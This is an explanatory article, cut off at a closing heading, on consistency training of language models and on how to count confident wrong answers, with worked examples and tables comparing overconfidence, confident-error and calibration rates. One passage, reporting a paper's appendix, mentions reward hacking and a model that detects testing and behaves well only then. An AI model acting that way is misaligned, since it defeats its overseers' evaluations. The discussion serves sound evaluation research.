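# Overconfidence rate as a check on consistency training of language models

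## What consistency training is and why agreement is not correctness

Consistency training is a family of methods for making a language model give the same answer to inputs with the same meaning. Developers want such methods because current models often fail to do this, and their answers may change when a question is reworded, laid out differently or asked again. Most of these methods don't need correct answers. They compare the model's outputs with one another, so they can make its answers consistent even when those answers are false.

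In *Mechanistically Guided LoRA Improves Paraphrase Consistency in Medical Vision-Language Models*, Sadanandan and Behzadan (2026) asked MedGemma-4B, a Google model that takes medical images and text, two questions about one chest X-ray. "Is there pleural effusion?" and "Is pleural fluid present?" both ask whether fluid has collected around the lung. They measured the margin for each question, which is the log-probability of "Yes" minus the log-probability of "No". The margin was 8.75 for the effusion wording and −0.625 for the fluid wording. If "Yes" and "No" are the only options, the probability of "Yes" fell from above 99.9% to about 35%. They picked this case because the answer flips. On 158 yes-or-no questions with known answers, the flip rate under rewording was 14.6%.

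Two radiologists who ask a model the same question in different words should get the same reading of an image. Outside medicine, *Same Question, Different Answers* (Faghih, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) raises a concern about fairness. People differ in dialect and in command of the language, so a model that is sensitive to wording serves some of them worse than others.

Average accuracy hides most of this instability. Faghih and colleagues tested 13 models on four benchmarks of factual and mathematical questions, with random sampling switched off, and found that rewording the questions usually changed accuracy by less than five percentage points. One small model, Qwen-3 1.7B, scored 16.9% on the TruthfulQA benchmark both with the original wordings and when they took each question's most common grade (correct, incorrect or not attempted) across paraphrases. Yet the two grades differed for 23%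 of the questions, with the gains and losses cancelling out. Multiple-choice tests show the same instability. In *On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs* (2025), which used six versions of each question, models chose at least two different options in 15–30% of cases.

### The terms

Suppose a developer asks a model for the capital of Australia in ten wordings. The model answers Sydney to seven of them, Canberra to two and Melbourne to one.

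A *wording* here means any version of a question that should not change its answer, whether a paraphrase, a new format or a different order of the answer options. *Consistency* is how far the answers match, either across wordings or across repeated samples of a single input. A model usually picks each word at random, weighted by the probabilities it assigns, so one input can produce several answers. *Agreement* measures consistency as the share of wordings or samples that give the most common answer, in this case 70%. Some studies compare answers in pairs instead, which gives a lower number. In this case, ten answers make 45 pairs, of which 22 match, or 49%.

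The *majority answer* is the most common one, Sydney. Some methods accept it only if it makes up more than half of the answers, as Sydney does. If the developer trains the model to say "Sydney" to all ten wordings, Sydney becomes a *pseudo-label*, an answer from the model's own output that training treats as correct. *Flip-Flop Consistency* (Hejabi, Rahmati and colleagues, 2025) builds pseudo-labels from a strict majority in this way.

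*Entropy* measures how spread out probabilities are over the possible answers. With natural logarithms, a 70/20/10 split has an entropy of 0.80, a 98/1/1 split has 0.11, and a split with all the probability on one answer has zero. The probabilities can be the model's own for a single input, or the share of each answer across different wordings, as in Faghih and colleagues' study.

*Confidence* is a number for how sure the model is, and it can be measured in three ways. The model may give the word "Sydney" a probability of 98%, its answers may agree 70% of the time across different wordings of the question, and it may state, if asked, that it is 90% sure. These are different quantities, so a claim about confidence is unclear unless it specifies which one.

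*Calibration* is how closely confidence matches accuracy over many answers. With perfect calibration, 80% of the answers given at 80% confidence are right. Agreement is only roughly calibrated. *When Agents Disagree With Themselves* (Mehta, 2026) ran four models ten times on each question, as agents that search for and read documents before answering. Agreement among the ten runs differed from the share of correct answers by an average of 9 to 17 percentage points, depending on the model.

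### The objective

One formula covers most of the methods. Africa and Mani (2026), in *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*, a study from the UK AI Security Institute, write it as

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{consistency}} = \mathbb{E}_{x,\tau_1,\tau_2}\left[\, d\big(f_\theta(x,\tau_1),\, f_\theta(x,\tau_2)\big) \right]$$

Here $x$ is an input, and $\tau_1$ and $\tau_2$ are two ways of presenting it or of sampling from it. The function $f_\theta$ is what the developer measures from the model with parameters $\theta$, which can be an answer, a set of probabilities, or internal activations. The function $d$ is the distance between two such measurements, and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over inputs and pairs of versions. Training adjusts the parameters to make the average distance between measurements on two versions of the same input as small as possible.

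Sadanandan and Behzadan's distance is a symmetric Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far apart two probability distributions are. For the two margins in the X-ray example, it is about 3.05. It would be zero if both wordings gave "Yes" 99% of the probability, if both gave "No" 99%, or if both were at 50/50. Africa and Mani write that "consistency is not the same as correctness", and this distance measures only consistency. No term in the formula refers to the correct answer, so the result does not depend on whether there is fluid around the lung.

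Consistency training is attractive because it uses the model's own outputs instead of correct answers, which are expensive to collect. Africa and Mani classify generating several answers and training on the one that scores best as a consistency method, and they find this practice in the training of the Llama, DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen 2.5 models.

Training a model to agree with itself could also make it more accurate. *The Consistency Hypothesis in Uncertainty Quantification for Large Language Models* (2025) describes the idea that correct answers tend to cluster together, while incorrect ones scatter because there are many ways to be wrong. Hejabi and colleagues start from the same premise. Where this holds, training the model towards the majority answer for every wording of a question corrects more answers than it makes wrong.

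But it holds on average, and training acts on individual questions. Suppose the model is also asked for the capital of Turkey in ten wordings, and says Ankara seven times and Istanbul three times. Across both questions, it is right on 9 of the 20 wordings, or 45%, before training. If training then makes it always give its own majority answer, it says Ankara ten times and Sydney ten times, so it is right on 10 of 20. Agreement has risen from 70% to 100% and accuracy from 45% to 50%, and both changes look like progress. But the model has lost its only correct answers about Australia, and none of the wordings now produces a sign of doubt.

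### Four combinations

A model can be consistent or inconsistent on a question, and its majority answer can be right or wrong. Developers want a model to be consistent and right. If it is inconsistent but right, it contains the knowledge, but some wordings of the question don't elicit it. If it is inconsistent and wrong, asking again will probably produce a different answer, which is at least a sign that the first one is unreliable. A consistently wrong model gives the same wrong answer again, so asking again doesn't reveal the error.

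Several studies sort answers along these lines. *SCOPE* (2025), a method for multiple-choice tests, asks each question five times and sets apart the questions on which the model picks a wrong option all five times. It reads these as a wrongly formed concept rather than as guessing. Mehta gives the shares of all four combinations for 200 questions from HotpotQA, a benchmark whose questions require facts from more than one document:

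| Combination | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | GPT-5 | Gemini 3 Pro | Llama 3.1 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consistent, right | 67.5% | 61.5% | 52.0% | 25.0% |
| Consistent, wrong | 10.0% | 9.0% | 9.0% | 5.5% |
| Inconsistent, right | 10.5% | 7.5% | 14.0% | 38.0% |
| Inconsistent, wrong | 5.5% | 7.0% | 19.0% | 14.0% |

Mehta counts a model as consistent on a question if its ten runs followed at most two different sequences of actions, and as inconsistent if they followed four or more. Questions with exactly three are left out, so the columns do not add up to 100%. Two runs can search differently and still reach the same answer, which may be why Llama is so often inconsistent and right. The consistent-and-wrong row is somewhat too high because, among the hardest questions, about 30% of such cases were correct answers in a form that the scoring missed, such as "Pasek and Paul" for "Pasek & Paul".

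Consistent wrong answers are the hardest to notice because people usually check for errors by asking again and seeing whether the answer changes. Mehta tried this check as a filter, accepting an answer only when three runs agreed. The accepted answers were right 87–88% of the time for Claude, GPT-5 and Llama, a clear gain over single runs, but only 73% of the time for Gemini. More than a quarter of Gemini's unanimous answers were therefore wrong, and a filter based on agreement cannot remove them.

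Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, tested how well error detectors catch wrong answers that a model gives consistently. They call a wrong answer a self-consistent error if 15 further samples all mean the same as the model's default answer. One common detector samples several answers, groups them by meaning and computes the entropy of the groups, treating high entropy as a sign of error. They scored detectors by AUROC, the probability that a detector ranks a random wrong answer as more suspicious than a random right one, where 0.5 is no better than guessing. On science questions answered by Llama 3.1 8B, the entropy detector scored 0.88 on errors that varied between samples and 0.46 on self-consistent ones. A detector trained on the model's internal activations did better, scoring 0.92 on errors that varied and 0.79 on self-consistent ones.

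Consistency training can turn a wrong answer on which the model wavered into one it gives confidently. Accuracy by majority answer stays the same, because the question scores zero both before and after training, while measures of consistency improve. This failure does raise the overconfidence rate, which is the share of a model's wrong answers that are confident.

### The case for optimising consistency

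Pres, Li and colleagues (2026) make the fullest argument for consistency training in *Position: It's Time to Optimize for Self-Consistency*. They argue that standard training scores each answer by itself and so misses some faults. For example, one user might suggest that the food additive MSG is safe and another that it is harmful. A model can agree with both, and each reply may score highly as a polite and plausible answer, since the contradiction appears only when someone compares the two.

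They propose a function $\phi$ that takes a set of related inputs and outputs and returns, in its simplest form, 0 if the outputs are consistent and −1 if they are not. Training then raises its average value, which amounts to lowering an average distance. They show that work on flattery of users, social bias, sensitivity to paraphrase and contradictory factual claims can all be described this way and can share a set of training tools. They also argue that the approach is practical, because judging whether two answers agree is much easier than writing a good answer, a language model can do the judging, and often nobody needs to know the correct answer. They expect the trained model to be more predictable and easier to audit.

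Pres and colleagues concede two practical problems. One is degenerate solutions, which satisfy the consistency measure but are useless, such as a model so cautious that it never says enough to contradict itself. Sadanandan and Behzadan found a more extreme case. When they trained MedGemma on the consistency term alone, the model learned to answer "Yes" to every question about every image. Its answers barely varied with the wording, and its accuracy fell to chance. They fixed this by adding a second loss term that rewards the correct answer, which requires knowing that answer. Pres and colleagues recommend combining consistency with ordinary training for helpfulness and specificity, or limiting how far training can move the model from its starting point. Either should prevent this kind of collapse, but it is less clear that either would correct a specific, helpful-sounding and false answer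 that the model already prefers.

Pres and colleagues also concede that consistency training may reduce capability. Some tasks benefit from sensitivity to context, and they leave open when consistency makes a model robust and when it causes what they call "harmful rigidity". They think a model that explained its own behaviour consistently would be worth having even with some loss of raw accuracy.

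In an appendix, Pres and colleagues discuss objections of principle to consistency training. If human ratings define what counts as consistent, training inherits the known weaknesses of such ratings, including reward hacking (scoring well without doing what the raters wanted) and people's tendency to favour persuasive explanations. Consistent behaviour also does not guarantee honesty. Strong pressure towards consistency across many situations might lead a model to form a stable representation of itself, which could help it detect when it is being tested and behave well only then. Pres and colleagues do not find these objections decisive, because they expect consistent models to be easier to oversee.

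Pres and colleagues open their paper by listing confident but incorrect responses among the failures that consistency is meant to address, so it is odd that neither the main text nor the appendix treats agreement on a wrong answer as a separate objection. Their remedy for these responses is a calibration objective, which compares the model's stated chance of being right with how often its sampled answers are right. They note that, unlike the objectives in the earlier case studies, this one needs an outside source of truth, because the model cannot determine on its own which of its answers are correct.

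## How to count confident wrong answers

Counting confident wrong answers requires known correct answers, as does Pres and colleagues' calibration objective. A developer who trains a model without correct answers still needs some to test it. The developer must also choose a measure of confidence, a threshold at which an answer counts as confident, and a total to divide by. Researchers make these choices differently, so percentages with similar names often measure different things.

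### Definitions in use

The term "overconfidence rate" has no standard definition. *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages* (2025) uses it for chatbot responses that are strongly worded but wrong. The paper defines the rate as a fraction of all responses, but its figure for GPT-4o, 15.22%, is a fraction of the strongly worded ones. If half of GPT-4o's responses were strongly worded, the rate as defined would be 7.61%.

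Here the overconfidence rate is the share of a model's wrong answers that are confident. Several studies report a share of this kind under another name, although not as a check on consistency training. Wang and Zhang (2026), in *From Meta-Thought to Execution*, trained models on maths problems by reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good outputs. They added a reward for confidence in right answers and a penalty for confidence in wrong ones. To measure confidence, they took every number that the model calculated on the way to its answer, found the highest entropy $H_{\max}$ among them, and computed

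$$c = e^{-H_{\max}}$$

The score $c$ equals 1 if the model was certain of every number, and falls towards 0 as its probabilities spread out at the number it was least certain of. Wang and Zhang then counted the wrong answers with $c$ above 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9. For Llama 3.1 8B, 24.43% of wrong answers were above 0.5 after standard training, compared with 15.34% after training with their method. For Qwen 2.5 7B, the shares were 12.33% and 10.37%. Their method also gave lower shares at the two higher thresholds.

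The paper also reports the same count for right answers, which is useful. After standard training, only 20.12% of Llama's right answers had confidence above 0.5, a slightly smaller share than among its wrong answers. The paper's own training method raised the share for right answers to 32.11%.

A threshold of 0.9 on this scale is stricter than a probability of 90%. If a model splits its probability 70/20/10 between three candidates, $c$ is 0.45, which is below the lowest threshold. A 98/1/1 split gives 0.89, just below the highest. A figure for "confident" errors is therefore hard to interpret without the threshold and the formula for $c$.

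An older way to count confident wrong answers is to check whether repeated samples give the same wrong answer. Fang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Counterfactual Debating with Preset Stances for Hallucination Elimination of LLMs*, tested GPT-3.5-turbo, an early ChatGPT model, on common-sense questions and factual claims. In one set-up, they drew seven answers to each question and called an error overconfident if six of the seven were the same wrong answer. About 40% of errors were overconfident by this rule. In two other set-ups, they drew three answers and required all three to match, and more than half of the errors did. They attribute the lower 40% figure to the larger number of samples and to a higher temperature, which makes the samples more random.

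The number of samples probably matters less than the temperature. A model with a 70% chance of giving a particular wrong answer each time has a 34% chance of giving it three times out of three and a 33% chance of giving it at least six times out of seven, so the two rules are about equally strict for that model. Rates based on agreement are comparable only if the sampling was the same, including the temperature and the prompts.

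Some studies use a relative threshold. *Overconfident Errors Need Stronger Correction* (2026) tracks the share of wrong answers whose confidence has grown relative to a reference model, so an answer that goes from 2% to 4% counts but one that stays at 99% does not. In *Quantifying Faithful Confidence Expression in Large Reasoning Models* (2026), "very high confidence" means the top quarter of wrong answers on each measure of confidence. This is a good way to find where the most confident errors lie, for instance in competition maths on one measure and in legal questions on another. But a quarter of wrong answers will always be in the top quarter, whatever effect training has. To compare a model before and after training, a developer needs a fixed numerical threshold chosen beforehand.

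Other studies divide by a different total. In *Can Legal AI Know When It Is Wrong?* (2026), the high-confidence error rate is the percentage of all legal cases on which a chatbot was wrong and rated its confidence at nine or more out of ten. The rate was 31.7% for Meta AI, 15.0% for Perplexity and 6.7% for ChatGPT. ChatGPT also had the highest average confidence, at 9.4, so a chatbot can have a low rate because it is wrong less often, not because it is less confident.

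*Prospective Hindsight* (2026) divides by the number of confident answers to get its overconfident-failure rate, the probability that a model fails after confidently predicting success. The choice of denominator can greatly change how common errors seem. In *When Judges Agree and Are Wrong* (2026), the same 1,213 consistent errors make up 5.24% of all observations and 60% of the wrong ones.

### One model, three rates

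Suppose a developer tests a model on 1,000 questions before and after consistency training, using the same confidence measure and threshold both times.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers | 300 | 280 |
| Confident wrong answers | 90 | 210 |
| All confident answers | 560 | 890 |
| Accuracy | 70% | 72% |
| Overconfidence rate (confident wrong ÷ all wrong) | 30% | 75% |
| Confident-error rate (confident wrong ÷ all questions) | 9% | 21% |
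| Share of confident answers that are wrong | 16.1% | 23.6% |

Accuracy has risen by two points, but all three of the other rates have become worse, by very different amounts.

The overconfidence rate is the share of wrong answers that the model gives with confidence at or above the threshold. It matters most when people use low confidence to decide which answers to check. Before training, someone who checked every answer below the threshold would read 440 answers and find 210 of the 300 errors. After training, the same person would read only 110 answers but find only 70 of the 280 errors.

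The confident-error rate measures how often users will get a confident wrong answer, so it is the best guide to total harm. A user who already has a confident answer needs to know the share of confident answers that are wrong. That share has changed least because training has also increased the number of confident right answers, from 470 to 680.

That last rate can fall even when the number of confident wrong answers rises. If training had left 130 confident wrong answers, up from 90, and 700 confident right ones, the rate would be 130 out of 830, or 15.7%, slightly below the original 16.1%. Conversely, *Prospective Hindsight* notes that a drop in overconfident failures lowers its rate only if the number of confident predictions doesn't also collapse.

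The overconfidence rate can also mislead because its denominator, the number of errors, changes with accuracy. Suppose a different training run cuts the errors from 300 to 100 and the confident errors from 90 to 60. The overconfidence rate doubles from 30% to 60%, even though accuracy rises to 90% and the confident-error rate falls from 9% to 6%. The overconfidence rate rises because hesitant errors fall from 210 to 40, a much larger proportional drop than in confident errors.

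The two rates have a simple relation:

$$\text{confident-error rate} = \text{error rate} \times \text{overconfidence rate}$$

The confident-error rate is 28% × 75% = 21% in the first case and 10% × 60% = 6% in the false alarm. Readers can calculate it themselves if a developer reports both the overconfidence rate and accuracy. A rise in both the overconfidence rate and the confident-error rate is a much stronger sign of harm than a rise in the overconfidence rate alone.

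All of these counts depend on correct scoring, and scoring mistakes push the overconfidence rate up. In *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models*, Meyer, Rossi and colleagues (2026) gave DeepSeek Flash and Claude Sonnet 5 the same 100 trivia questions. Automatic matching marked 14 of DeepSeek's answers wrong. The researchers read these answers, found that four were right, and dropped one more because the correct answer was in dispute, which left nine real errors. One typical matching mistake was rejecting "Hazell" where the answer key had "James Hazell".

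Models are often confident when they are right, so right answers that the scorer marks wrong tend to be counted as confident errors. If three of nine real errors are confident, the overconfidence rate is 33%. Mistakenly counting four confident right answers as errors raises the rate to seven out of 13, or 54%. *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026), an audit of question-answering agents from six AI developers, found a difference of about this size between two scorings. Under the original scoring, the agents had stated a confidence of 80 or more out of 100 for 120 of the 167 answers marked wrong, or 72%. Under a provisional second scoring, the share was about 50%.

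### What expected calibration error adds and hides

Many papers on confidence report expected calibration error (ECE) and don't count confident errors. Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, give the usual formula. They sort $N$ answers into $M$ bins by confidence and compare the average confidence in each bin, $\text{conf}(B_m)$, with the share of its answers that are right, $\text{acc}(B_m)$:

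$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{N}\,\big|\text{conf}(B_m) - \text{acc}(B_m)\big|$$

Suppose the confident answers in the 1,000-question example have an average confidence of 95% and the others 60%. With one bin per group, ECE rises from about 10% to about 19%, so it would reveal the problem in this case.

ECE makes up for two weaknesses of the overconfidence rate because it needs no threshold and compares errors with what the model's confidence implies. Even a perfectly calibrated model makes confident errors. If it gives 900 answers at 90% confidence and 100 at 50%, it should get 90 of the first group and 50 of the second wrong. With a threshold of 80%, 90 of the 140 errors are confident, so the overconfidence rate is 64%. ECE is zero because the error rate in each group matches the model's confidence.

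But ECE measures only the size of the gap, so an overconfident model and an underconfident one can have the same ECE. Steyvers and colleagues measured confidence by token probability and found that GPT-3.5 and Google's PaLM 2 were overconfident on multiple-choice questions, while a GPT-4o model was somewhat underconfident on short trivia answers.

Expected calibration error (ECE) can improve during consistency training even when the model becomes overconfident, which is the change a developer is looking for. Suppose a model is right on 72% of questions and gives every answer at 50% confidence. Its ECE is 22%. If training raises every confidence to 90% without changing any answers, ECE falls to 18%, but the overconfidence rate at a threshold of 80% rises from zero to 100%.

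Steyvers and colleagues also report a one-sided measure, Overconfidence Error:

$$\text{OE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{N}\,\text{conf}(B_m)\,\max\big(0,\ \text{conf}(B_m) - \text{acc}(B_m)\big)$$

Bins in which the model is underconfident add nothing to OE, and a gap at high confidence gets more weight than the same gap at low confidence. In the example just given, OE rises from zero to 0.9 × 0.18, or about 0.16, so it shows the change that ECE misses. But OE is still an average over bins, so it doesn't give the number of confident errors.

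ECE also doesn't measure how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. In *Calibration Is Not Enough*, Xia, Ulmer and colleagues (2026) simulated a predictor that gives 50% confidence to every answer when half of the answers are right. Its ECE was zero, but its AUROC was only 0.5, the level of guessing. They found a similar mismatch in averages over 11 real models on PopQA, a set of factual questions. A score computed from the models' internal attention had an ECE of 0.05 but an AUROC of only 0.61. The token probability of the answer had a much worse ECE, 0.39, but an AUROC of 0.84.

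*Guarding the Meaning* (2025) trained guard models, which classify text as safe or unsafe, to give the same label to paraphrases. Accuracy and calibration both improved, although the training did not target calibration. So consistency training doesn't have to make a model overconfident. But a model's calibration score can improve even as it makes more confident errors, as the example of the 72% model shows, and ruling that out requires counting those errors separately.

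### Token probability, agreement and stated confidence

Token probability is the most direct measure where a developer has access to it. For multiple-choice questions, Steyvers and colleagues took the probabilities of the letters A to D and scaled them to add up to one. Free-form answers are harder to measure because a model divides its probability between many phrasings of the same answer. For these, Steyvers and colleagues used the P(True) method, in which they showed the model its own answer, asked whether it was true or false, and took the probability of "true".

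Users normally don't see token probabilities. In the same study, people who read the models' ordinary explanations could barely tell right answers from wrong ones (AUROC 0.59 to 0.60), while the models' own probabilities separated them better (0.75 to 0.78). A model can therefore assign a wrong answer a low probability and still mislead people if its wording expresses no doubt.

Agreement between repeated answers can be measured without access to the model's internals, but it is coarse and often a weaker signal. Meyer and colleagues drew three extra answers to each of the 99 trivia questions they kept and measured how many matched the original. Agreement had an AUROC of 0.765 for DeepSeek and 0.790 for Sonnet, while the numerical confidence the models gave with their answers did much better, at 0.956 and 0.937. All three extra answers matched the original in four of DeepSeek's nine errors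 and two of Sonnet's eight. With so few errors, these shares could easily have come out differently.

High agreement also doesn't necessarily mean high accuracy. *Generalization of Fine-Tuned Uncertainty Communication and Metacognition in Large Language Models* (2025) gives the example that an agreement of eight out of ten on the MMLU-Pro benchmark might correspond to an accuracy of 0.35. Some agreement comes from an option's position rather than its content, as when a model tends to pick "C". In *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026), a test that shuffled the answer options in GPQA, a set of hard multiple-choice questions, showed that position accounted for part of the agreement.

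Stated confidence is easy to collect, but the values may cluster near the top of the scale. According to *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong*, GPT-5.6-sol gave almost all of its answers a confidence between 90 and 100. Its average stated confidence was about 98, and it was right about 82% of the time. With a threshold of 80, nearly every error from such a model already counts as confident before consistency training, so the overconfidence rate can barely rise. A developer then needs a higher threshold or another measure.

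The three measures can move in opposite directions. *Confident in a Confidence Score* (2026) tracked models through supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model on example answers. Measures based on token probability tended towards relative overconfidence, in which confidence rises although the quality of the output falls. Measures based on consistency tended towards relative underconfidence. Using different measures, one developer could conclude that fine-tuning had made a model overconfident and another that it had made the same model underconfident.

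### Rewording the confidence question

Stated confidence can depend on how the question is asked. Meyer and colleagues held each answer fixed and asked for the confidence again in two other ways, once as the probability that the answer was right, on a scale from 0 to 100, and once as the probability that it was wrong, which they subtracted from one. The scores differed from the original ones by 0.043 to 0.084 on average, and between 4% and 9% of answers crossed a threshold of 0.8.

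A few wrong answers crossing the confidence threshold can change the overconfidence rate a lot, because the rate depends only on errors, which are rare. In DeepSeek's case, one rewording moved nine of 99 answers across the threshold, and the model made only nine errors in total. If two of the answers that crossed were errors and both moved in the same direction, the overconfidence rate would change by 22 percentage points without any training.

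Xia and colleagues report greater stability. They reworded the instructions in ten ways, such as "answer the question" and "provide an answer to the question", and compared the confidence scores when the answer's meaning stayed the same. Their robustness score is one minus the average standard deviation, so 1 means that confidence never changed. On the science set SciQ and on PopQA, stated confidence scored 0.98 to 0.99, compared with 0.93 to 0.95 for P(True) and 0.94 to 0.95 for token probability.

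The two studies are more similar than they appear. Both used a P(True) question, but Meyer and colleagues, who found the scores unstable, had the model state a number, while Xia and colleagues used a token probability. A standard deviation of 0.05 to 0.07 is of the same order as the shifts Meyer and colleagues saw. Meyer and colleagues also changed the confidence question itself, and even reversed it, while Xia and colleagues made milder changes to the instructions.

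Stated confidence can stay stable under rewording because it is nearly always high, in which case it can't show which answers are wrong. Xia and colleagues tested whether confidence changes when a model gives an answer with a different meaning. It should, since two different answers are rarely equally likely to be right. Stated confidence hardly changed, with a sensitivity of 0.03 on SciQ and 0.07 on PopQA, compared with 0.18 and 0.25 for P(True). Stated confidence also had an ECE of 0.61 on PopQA.

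The confidence question has to stay exactly the same before and after training for the overconfidence rates to be comparable. Asking it in a second wording as well can show whether the rate changes more with training than with wording alone.

### Trained confidence follows consistency

A developer could try to avoid these problems by training a model to predict when it will be right. Yax, Palminteri and Oudeyer (2026) did this with ten open models in *LLMs learn different forms of metacognition*. Each model learned to predict, before answering a multiple-choice question, how much probability it would give to the correct option. The test questions came from different topics than the training questions. Before training, the models' stated confidence barely correlated with their accuracy (0.04). After training, the correlation was 0.73, although part of the gain may come from reading the prediction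 off the model's internal activations instead of asking the model for a number.

They then compared the predictions with output consistency, which they define as

$$1 - \frac{H}{\log M}$$

where $H$ is the entropy of the model's probabilities over the $M$ options. It is 0 if all options are equally likely and 1 if one option has all the probability. The formula doesn't involve the correct answer.

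For Qwen3.5-9B on medical questions, the trained confidence correlated at 0.94 with output consistency and 0.81 with accuracy. The difference came mainly from questions where the model consistently chose a wrong option. Its accuracy on those questions was close to zero, but the trained confidence was often high. The trained confidence never fell below 25%, which is chance level with four options.

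On arithmetic questions, confidence instead correlated more strongly with accuracy (0.99) than with consistency (0.84). Yax and colleagues explain that the arithmetic test questions were very similar to the training questions, so the models could learn how well they do on that kind of question. When the arithmetic-trained models were tested on science and medicine, confidence followed consistency again. Yax and colleagues think a model may be as confident in a false belief as in a true one, and that such errors may not be detectable from within the model.

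The study did not involve consistency training, and it used fairly small models that answered without reasoning first. But its result suggests a problem with using trained confidence as a check. Suppose a model gives a wrong option 70% of its probability, and gives 20% and 10% to two of the other three. Its output consistency is 0.42. If consistency training shifts the split to 98%, 1% and 1%, output consistency rises to 0.92. A confidence score that follows output consistency would also rise, even though the answer is still wrong. The score should be more reliable on questions similar to those with known answers.

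### Why agreement on the trained wordings is circular

Agreement across the wordings used in training is the least suitable measure of confidence here, because consistency training is designed to raise it. In the earlier example, the model answered Sydney to seven of ten wordings. If an answer counts as confident at 80% agreement, Sydney is a hesitant error before training and a confident one afterwards. The same shift from hesitant to confident happens on every question where training works, whether the answer is right or wrong.

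If training succeeds completely, agreement is 100% on every question. The overconfidence rate is then also 100%, and the other two rates both equal the ordinary error rate, so the three rates add no information beyond accuracy. A rise in this version of the overconfidence rate shows that the training worked, but not whether the model has become surer of its errors in any other sense.

A model that gives the same answer to every wording of a question may still be uncertain. With random sampling switched off, a model always gives its most probable answer. If it assigns Sydney 51% and Canberra 49% for all ten wordings of a question about Australia's capital, it will answer Sydney ten times. Agreement across wordings is then 100%, while token probability is 51%. Repeated random samples of one wording would still reveal the uncertainty, because about half of them would be Canberra.

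The developer therefore needs a measure that the training objective doesn't directly raise, and the choice depends on the objective. Training on pseudo-labels raises their token probability, so an increase on those questions is expected. Sadanandan and Behzadan's divergence doesn't directly raise token probability, since a shared 50/50 split already satisfies it. With that objective, a rise in token probability on wrong answers is a real finding. Neither objective directly affects stated confidence, so the developer can use it with both, as long as nobody trained the model on it.

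Testing the model on wordings it never saw in training is a partial remedy. This shows whether its consistency extends beyond the training set, but a model that has learned to ignore wording in general will also give the same answer to new wordings, whether that answer is right or wrong. *Consistent but Dangerous* (2026) compared five medical models or model versions, some of them fine-tuned for consistency across paraphrases, on two sets of chest X-rays. The models that changed their answers least often under rewording also had the largest share of answers that stayed the same when the researchers removed the X-ray. Their consistency was high partly because many of their answers didn't depend on the image, which testing more wordings would not have revealed.

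## How many wrong answers are already consistent before training

A model may give many of its wrong answers consistently before consistency training. A developer needs to measure this share first, because it limits how many more wrong answers training can make consistent. If 40 of a model's 100 wrong answers are already consistent, training can make at most the other 60 consistent. If 85 are, training can add at most 15, and a high overconfidence rate afterwards mostly reflects the original model. Training towards majority answers also reinforces answers the model already gives, so its errors before training help predict which errors will become more consistent.

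### Shares by model and task

About 60% of wrong answers to finance questions were consistent in one study. *When Judges Agree and Are Wrong* tested GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 on 800 questions, 200 from each of four sources: two levels of the Chartered Financial Analyst (CFA) exams, an exam in technical market analysis, and FinQA, which requires calculations from financial tables. Other models altered each question in up to ten ways, such as paraphrasing it, translating it or reordering its options, and wrote three versions of each kind. The consistency score is one minus the normalised entropy of the four answers to the original and its three versions. Of 2,014 wrong answers, 1,213 scored 0.80 or more, and in 77.7% of those the model gave the same wrong answer every time.

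The share of consistent errors changes little with the threshold, from 7.2% of all observations at 0.50 to 5.05% at 1.00. The paper takes this as evidence that few of these errors are borderline cases. But much of this stability comes from how the score is calculated. With four answers, the score is 0.59 if three match and 1 if all four match, with no possible values in between, so a threshold of 0.80 should require all four to match. Nearly all of the 1,213 errors should then be identical, rather than 77.7%, so the two measures probably use different rules for when answers match.

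The share of wrong answers that are consistent before training varies a lot by task, even within finance. The paper's counts imply that it was 48% on the first-level CFA exam, 58% on the second level, 60% on the market analysis exam and 83% on FinQA.

The share of wrong answers that are already consistent also varies by model. In the audit *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, 53 participants in a graduate computing course ran OpenAI's gpt-4.1 models on GPQA and on AIME, a mathematics competition with whole-number answers, and drew 50 samples per question. Eighteen of them compared gpt-4.1 with the smaller gpt-4.1-mini on 182 GPQA questions. In 77% of cases, at least 80% of gpt-4.1's samples agreed, and the majority answer was wrong in 48% of those cases (95% confidence interval 40% to 56%). These figures imply that about 71% of gpt-4.1's wrong majority answers had at least 80% agreement, compared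 with about 47% for gpt-4.1-mini. On these questions, gpt-4.1 was no more accurate than gpt-4.1-mini (48% against 52%).

The 48% figure is for a 2025 model that answered without reasoning first. The best models in Vals AI's *GPQA Diamond* (2026), a ranking on the same questions, score about 95%, so only a small fraction of their high-agreement answers can be wrong. A large share of their remaining errors could still be consistent.

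Agents show a similar spread between models. Mehta reports that 61% of Claude Sonnet 4.5's errors on HotpotQA were consistent, compared with 25% of Llama 3.1 70B's. Mehta also looked at 36 hard questions, on which the four models were right less than 40% of the time on average. The models behaved consistently in 61 cases, and the scoring marked 52 of them wrong. About 30% of the 52 were the scoring mistakes described earlier, which leaves roughly 36 real errors, or 60% of the consistent cases. A high error rate is unsurprising, since Mehta selected these questions for low accuracy.

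| Model | Questions | What counts as consistent | Consistent share of wrong answers | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 | CFA level 1 | Score of 0.80 or more over four versions | 48% | *When Judges Agree and Are Wrong* |
| GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 | FinQA | Score of 0.80 or more over four versions | 83% | *When Judges Agree and Are Wrong* |
| gpt-4.1 | GPQA | At least 80% of 50 samples agree | 71% | *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* |
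| gpt-4.1-mini | GPQA | At least 80% of 50 samples agree | 47% | *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | HotpotQA | At most two action sequences in ten runs | 61% | Mehta |
| Llama 3.1 70B | HotpotQA | At most two action sequences in ten runs | 25% | Mehta |

Only rows from the same study are comparable, because studies differ in how strictly they define consistency. For example, a model that gives a particular wrong answer 85% of the time has a 52% chance of giving it four times out of four, but only a 7% chance of giving it 16 times out of 16.

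### Larger models and reasoning

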